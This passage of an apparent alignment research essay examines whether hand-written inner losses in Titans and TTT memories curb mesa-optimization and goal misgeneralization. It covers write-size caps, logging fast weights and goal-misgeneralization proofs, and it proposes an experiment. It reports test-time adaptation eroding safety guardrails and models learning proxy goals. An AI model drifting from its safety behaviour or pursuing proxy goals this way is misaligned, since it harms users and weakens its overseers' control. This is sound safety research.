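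A hand-written loss can also match a learned one. If lower layers give the memory a token that contains both the current item and the previous one, and θ_K picks out the previous item while θ_V picks out the current one, the hand-written loss becomes ‖Wsₜ₋₁ − sₜ‖². Apart from a constant, this is the learned objective from the 2023 experiments. Von Oswald and colleagues rely on this in their hand-designed mesa-layer, the forerunner of the layer in MesaNet. A network with one standard attention layer to form the pairs and one mesa-layer had a lower error than the seven-layer transformer. They reserve "mesa-optimizer" for a process that a network acquires through training, so by their usage the mesa-layer isn't one.

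That result fits a conjecture by Hubinger and colleagues, who suggested that the more optimization developers build in, the less a network needs to learn for itself. A good built-in solver made five further layers unnecessary on these tasks. But a key-value memory only solves one type of problem, fitting stored values to keys. If other kinds of search also help predict text, such as working out what a character in a story will do to get what they want, the network is still under pressure to learn them. Hubinger and colleagues also expected that networks able to save and recall information would develop optimizers more easily, because they can spread a computation over many steps. A long-lasting memory provides that ability, so adding one could make a learned optimizer more likely as well as reduce the need for it. Nobody appears to have tested which effect is larger in a TTT or Titans language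 model.

Alignment researchers seem to have written little about Titans or TTT layers in terms of mesa-optimization, though LessWrong commenters did discuss the mesa-layer when it appeared. One thought it better to understand and engineer mesa-optimization than to have it emerge unexplained. Another doubted that such layers would give developers much control over what the whole network ends up optimizing for. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, a later LessWrong post, warns that alignment research that assumes a model's weights stay frozen after release may no longer apply if continual learning methods scale. This concern applies to any model whose weights change during use, whether or not its inner loss is a mesa-objective.

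## Whether fixing the inner loss keeps a model's goals from diverging

Writing an inner loss by hand might make it harder for training to produce a model with the wrong goal, whether or not the loss counts as a mesa-objective. Developers can read a hand-written loss, and under some conditions they can limit how far each token changes the memory. But training still determines the targets, the gates and the rest of the network, and a wrong goal could come from any of them. No published experiment appears to test goal misgeneralization in a model with a TTT or Titans memory, so the arguments on both sides rely on algebra and on results from related systems.

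### What developers can read and log

A designer who chooses squared error for a matrix memory knows that each single-token write will bring the memory's answer for that key closer to the value, as long as the key has length one and the step size is below 1. This holds whatever projections the model learns. Developers can also log the recall error, the gates and the size of the write at each step. Waide and Lieck (2026) plotted these quantities in *Decision Titan* for an agent with a Titans memory, which helped them explain how the successful agents retained information.

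Logs from two versions of a model are harder to compare. Training sets the values and can change their scale, so an error of 2 may be large in one version and trivial in the other. Dividing each error by the length of its value vector corrects for scale, but the two versions may still store different things.

A trained loss network would remove the guarantee that updates move the memory toward its target. It might behave like squared error on most inputs but push the memory away from its target on a rare kind of input. Nobody could tell this from the network's weights, so developers would have to feed it pairs of recalled and stored values and look at the updates. Each value is a list of hundreds of numbers, so they could test only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs.

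### How large one write can be

With squared error, a matrix memory adds 2η(v − Wk)kᵀ to its fast weights. Titans and the MIRAS models rescale keys and queries to length one, and for keys of that length the size of the write is

‖ΔW‖ = 2η ‖v − Wk‖

A query of length one overlaps the key by at most 1, so an update changes no answer by more than 2η times the recall error. If the memory has 6:40 for Marta's train, a message gives 7:10 and η is 1/4, the error is 30 minutes and no answer changes by more than 15. This limit grows with the error, so a misprint that gives her arrival as 18:40 creates a 12-hour error and moves the stored time by six hours.

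Behrouz and colleagues derive a version of the Huber loss that avoids this. It measures the length of the whole error vector, and once that length passes the threshold δ, the correction keeps its direction but stops growing:

‖ΔW‖ ≤ ηδ

With a threshold of 10 minutes and η still at 1/4, no single message can move an answer by more than 2.5 minutes. The misprint does little harm, but after a real delay of 30 minutes, it takes eight messages to bring the error down to 10 minutes.

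In existing models, this cap is looser or absent. Trained gates produce η and δ, so training sets the cap. Sun and colleagues fix a base rate by hand, which caps η, and a designer could cap δ in the same way. The outer loop could still change the units. If θ_V stored hours instead of minutes, a cap of 2.5 would allow a change of 2.5 hours, and later layers could convert the result back. To prevent this, a designer would also have to fix the length of the values.

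Yaad's form of the Huber loss limits the correction separately in each channel. For a matrix memory with 1,000 channels, the cap on the whole correction would be about 32 times (√1,000) as large. Yaad's memory also has two layers, and the size of a write to one depends on the weights of the other, so unit-length keys no longer guarantee a limit on that size. Momentum loosens the limit in Titans because, with μ at 0.95, the carried-over corrections can total 20 times the original write.

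Capping the size of updates also doesn't require a hand-specified loss. Feng and colleagues' In-Place TTT limits the size of each update directly, and developers could do the same with updates from a trained loss network. Concern about large updates is therefore a good reason to cap them but only a weak reason to specify the loss by hand.

### Targets that fit only the training data

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two ways a model can end up with a wrong goal. In goal misspecification, a developer or user gives it an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. In goal misgeneralization, the model draws an incorrect general lesson from its training data. Both can happen when the inner loss is hand-written and the projections are learned. The designer may have specified accurate recall when users need useful answers, and the outer loop may have learned to store something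 that was useful only in training.

If the last clock time mentioned in every training thread is the arrival time, the outer loop could learn projections that store the last time mentioned under the traveler's name. Suppose a user's thread about Marta ends with a message that her return train is at 9:15. The memory stores 9:15, the inner loss falls as it should, and the model tells the user to meet Marta at 9:15, two hours after she arrives. The write is an ordinary size, so a cap on write size wouldn't prevent the mistake, and a log of errors and gates would look normal.

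Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when ordinary training can fail to prevent such a mistake. They consider an agent that trains on many levels of a game, with scores between 0 and 1. A level distinguishes the true goal from a proxy if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still score more than some amount C below the best true score. They prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, an agent that pursues only the proxy can count as nearly optimal.

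For example, suppose 2% of the training levels distinguish the goals and training accepts any agent within 0.05 of the best score. An agent that ignores the true goal loses at most 0.02, so training accepts it. If every level after release distinguishes the goals and C is 0.5, the same agent can fall short by more than 0.5.

The proof applies whether the agent has a squared-error memory, a learned inner loss or no memory at all, as long as the network can represent the proxy policy. A fixed inner loss could help prevent goals from diverging only by making that policy impossible to represent or making training less likely to find it. Squared error doesn't obviously do either, because it can be used with any target.

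The best reply is that a fixed formula leaves fewer places to look for the fault. With squared error, developers only have to examine the targets and the gates, whereas a learned loss could pick the wrong target and also fit it in some strange way. Developers can also change the training data, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest below the best possible score. This adversary can easily exploit an agent that ignores the true goal. They prove that an agent within ε of the best worst-case result stays within ε of the best true score on any mix of the same levels.

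In grid-world experiments, current versions of this method were more robust than standard training but still sometimes failed. The method also depends on developers being able to generate the distinguishing levels and score them correctly. It works through the outer loop, so it would help as much with a learned inner loss as with a hand-specified one.

### Titans memory in a reinforcement-learning agent

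Waide and Lieck's agent, Decision Titan, is a small example of the kind of system such a test would need. It learns from recorded episodes by predicting the next action from earlier observations and actions and the reward still to come. One of its three layers has a Titans memory, which starts every episode from the same trained weights.

In its task, X-Maze, the agent receives a list of up to ten instructions, each one of ten symbols, waits for a number of steps, and then has to repeat the list in order, with no physical maze to navigate. It loses a point for each mistake, so a perfect score is 0. By the end of the wait, the instructions are outside the range of its attention, so only the memory can retain them.

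The inner loss was the same in all these tests, but the agent's recall depended heavily on the labels it was given. When each instruction came with its position in the list and the later prompt gave the same number, the agent scored 0. When only the prompt gave the number, it scored between −0.16 and −0.72, depending on how the model represented time. When the prompt was a single signal that the wait was over, it scored about −5.7, compared with −9 for random answers. Waide and Lieck explain that the projections can only link a query to a key if the two inputs have something in common.

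Agents trained with the same hand-specified inner loss also learned different gate settings, which gave them two different ways of remembering. In every successful run with momentum, exactly one of the memory's parallel networks kept its momentum gate at around 0.95. In one of these runs, the forgetting gate stayed near 0.3, which would leave about 0.06% of a stored item after 21 updates, so momentum must have carried most of the information. Without momentum, no agent at first learned the task at waits of about 50 or 100 steps. After longer training at the shorter wait, two agents learned it, and their forgetting gates had fallen to about 0.05.

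With the best way of representing time, agents trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps could repeat the list perfectly after 175 steps. But they failed at some much shorter waits. Waide and Lieck suggest that the repeated correction had not yet built up enough strength. Gates that suit the training data can therefore fail on inputs that look easier.

These are failures of recall, a weaker finding than a wrong goal. Every episode had one correct answer, and the recorded behavior came from a program that always gave it, so the agent had no rival goal to learn. The experiment still supports one step of the argument for divergence, because training fitted the gates closely to a narrow range of conditions while the loss stayed fixed.

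### Goals outside the memory

A model may learn a wrong goal for reasons unrelated to its test-time memory. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents, none with a test-time memory, to find an object of a particular color and shape in small mazes. Some agents trained on one object and others on two, one after the other. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

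Scores for each object, fitted to an agent's choices on three-quarters of the pairs, predicted its more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.7% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences over combinations they had never seen in training. Agents that trained on two objects kept some of their preference for the first object's features, even when the second didn't share them. When the two objects had a feature in common, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences a lot.

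All of these preferences were in ordinary weights. Adding a memory with a hand-specified loss would not stop the other layers from learning the same preferences. The memory could correctly return both the color and the shape of an object, and a later layer could still base the model's choice on color alone.

Defenders of a hand-specified loss can answer that every trained network has this problem. Frozen weights are easier to examine than fast weights because they are the same for every user. Developers can switch off the inner updates and repeat the test, and if the preference remains, it doesn't depend on what the memory writes. Such tests would help them find a wrong goal but wouldn't prevent one. The main argument that a hand-specified loss would help prevent one is still Hubinger and colleagues' untested conjecture about built-in optimization.

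### A memory that stores what it reads

A model's behavior can also change because its memory works well. In the earlier example, a thread of confident guesses made a model less ready to admit ignorance. A key-value memory that stored such a thread accurately could have the same effect while its recall error stayed low.

There is some evidence of such shifts in models that update ordinary weights instead of a separate memory. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured the share of harmful requests that drew at least one unsafe answer in ten. Adapting to the prompt alone raised that share from 4% to 17% on average, although the weights were reset each time and the largest models barely changed.

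The usual reply is that a transformer can also pick up habits from its context without changing any weights. Fast weights would be a special danger only if the same text shifted behavior more through them than through attention, and no one seems to have compared the two directly. Resetting the fast weights at the end of a sequence also ends the effect, although a single sequence may be long enough to do harm.

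In the most closely related safety experiment on a model with a delta-rule memory, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory deliberately changed the memory's contents. *Safin-1* (2026) describes the team's language models, which have 4 billion and 35 billion parameters and combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. In 16 of these layers, the model saves a copy of the matrix memory every 512 tokens, and a trained router decides which saved copies, if any, to read for each token. The team added a matrix to each of these 16 layers and trained only the added matrices, which are together called the Safety State. The training data had 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 915 harmless requests with helpful answers, and each request appeared with three different amounts of earlier conversation before it. For comparison, the team trained LoRA, a standard set of small add-on matrices, on the same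 data.

| Model | Version | Successful attacks (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average capability score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | No addition | 6.65 | 8.60 | 71.61 |
| 4B | Safety State | 3.84 | 9.00 | 69.86 |
| 4B | LoRA | 5.33 | 13.60 | 69.05 |
| 35B | No addition | 5.89 | 17.60 | 82.07 |
| 35B | Safety State | 2.81 | 19.60 | 78.64 |
| 35B | LoRA | 3.04 | 27.60 | 79.36 |

The Safety State cut successful attacks by 42% in the smaller model and 52% in the larger one, with far fewer needless refusals than LoRA. It also lowered average capability by 1.8 and 3.4 points, respectively. The delta rule was the same with and without it, so a model's response to a harmful request depends on the contents of its memory as well as the rule for writing to it. Presumably the same slot could hold a matrix that made the model less safe.

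Ordinary training on labeled examples produced the Safety State, so the result doesn't show that a model could drift this far just by reading. The developers ran the tests themselves. Every version in *Safin-1* has a delta-rule memory, so the comparison can't show whether the memory affects safety.

### Keeping fast weights between sessions

Many of these replies depend on resetting the fast weights between sessions. If a developer kept them instead, a misprint or a bad habit could last until something overwrote it. If two users shared a memory, the model could also mix up their facts, for instance when both have a friend called Marta.

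Forgetting gives some protection because it limits how far the writes can accumulate. If each write is at most c in size, there is no momentum, and the memory erases at least a fraction α of its contents at each token, the accumulated effect of the writes can never exceed c/α, however many sessions the memory processes. With c at 0.01 and α at 0.001, the limit is 10. But forgetting also erases the starting weights W₀, leaving less than 1% of them after 5,000 tokens. The developers tested the model with a memory that starts at W₀, so after a few sessions users would have a memory that nobody had tested. Without forgetting, the starting weights would remain, but the writes would no longer have this limit.

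Ordinary training resets the memory for each sequence, so it doesn't prepare the frozen layers for a memory that has been updated for much longer. Waide and Lieck's agents failed once the wait reached about 200 steps, twice the longest wait in training. They think the most likely cause is that every update changes the memory slightly, even when there is nothing worth storing, which gradually corrupts what it holds. They suggest using memories that change only a few entries at a time.

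Small biases in the learned targets would also matter more in a persistent memory. A value projection that slightly favors one kind of content has little effect in a single thread, but over many threads the memory could slowly fill with that content. The model's answers would then affect what its user writes next, and the memory would store that too. None of this would show up in the inner loss.

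Developers could save copies of the memory, test each copy on a fixed set of questions and return to an earlier one if the answers drift. They would have to do this for every user, since each memory would be different. The Safety State suggests keeping long-lived content in a separate matrix that developers can remove without changing the rest of the model.

### An experiment that could settle the question

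Researchers could combine the memory task in X-Maze with the rival goals in Brown and Young's mazes. An agent sees a colored shape at the start of an episode. After a wait longer than its attention range, it meets two objects and must go to the one that matches. In most training episodes, one object matches both the color and the shape and the other matches neither, so "match the color" and "match the shape" earn the same reward. At test time, the agent sees a red cross and later must choose between a red ring and a blue cross.

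The researchers would pick one goal as the intended one and reward only that goal in a small share of training episodes where the two differ. They could set the share at 0%, 1%, 2% and 5% to see how much correction each network needs. At 0%, training gives no information about which goal is intended, so that condition measures only the network's built-in leaning. Brown and Young found that shape tends to influence their agents more than color, so the researchers should run the experiment with each goal as the intended one.

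They would train the same network with three versions of the memory:

| Version | Projections | Inner loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen projections | Random, never trained | Squared error |
| Learned projections | Trained | Squared error |
| Learned loss | Trained | A small trained network |

The version with frozen projections also needs constant gates and a fixed encoding of what the agent sees, because trained lower layers could otherwise change the targets. A random square matrix almost always preserves all the information in its input, so this memory can still store both color and shape. Han and colleagues' absolute-error classifier, whose value projection got no training signal, suggests that such a network can still learn.

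The outer loop should send gradients through the whole episode. Waide and Lieck cut the gradients between chunks, and they concluded that their agents discovered useful memories partly by chance. Their longest training episodes had about 120 steps, and each test ran on an eighth of one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, so full gradients should be feasible at this scale.

The comparison should include only agents that reach the same high score in training, because an agent that has forgotten the cue chooses more or less at random and so appears to pursue the wrong goal half the time. Each trained agent should count as one observation, because all its episodes share whatever goal it learned. In the hardest X-Maze setting, between one and five runs out of five succeeded, so the researchers would have to train many more agents than they compare. With 20 successful agents per version, if 25% pursued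 the wrong goal in one version and 60% in the other, the difference would be about 2.4 standard errors.

If agents with a learned loss pursued the wrong goal clearly more often than agents with learned projections, the hand-written formula would be limiting divergence. If both did about equally badly and agents with frozen projections did better, the learned projections would be the likely source of the problem, and fixing only the formula would give little protection. If all three did about equally badly, the goal would probably lie in the rest of the network. If the learned loss did best, for instance by keeping both features where squared error with learned projections kept one, that would count against writing the loss by hand.

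The researchers could also locate the goal in each agent by training a simple readout to recover the color and the shape from the memory just before the choice. If the memory holds both and the agent still follows the wrong one, the fault is in the layers that use the memory. If it holds only the wrong one, the inner task has already discarded what the agent needed. The researchers could then repeat the test without resetting the fast weights between episodes. If the share of wrong choices grew from one episode to the next, the reset would be preventing some of the errors that people credit the loss with preventing.
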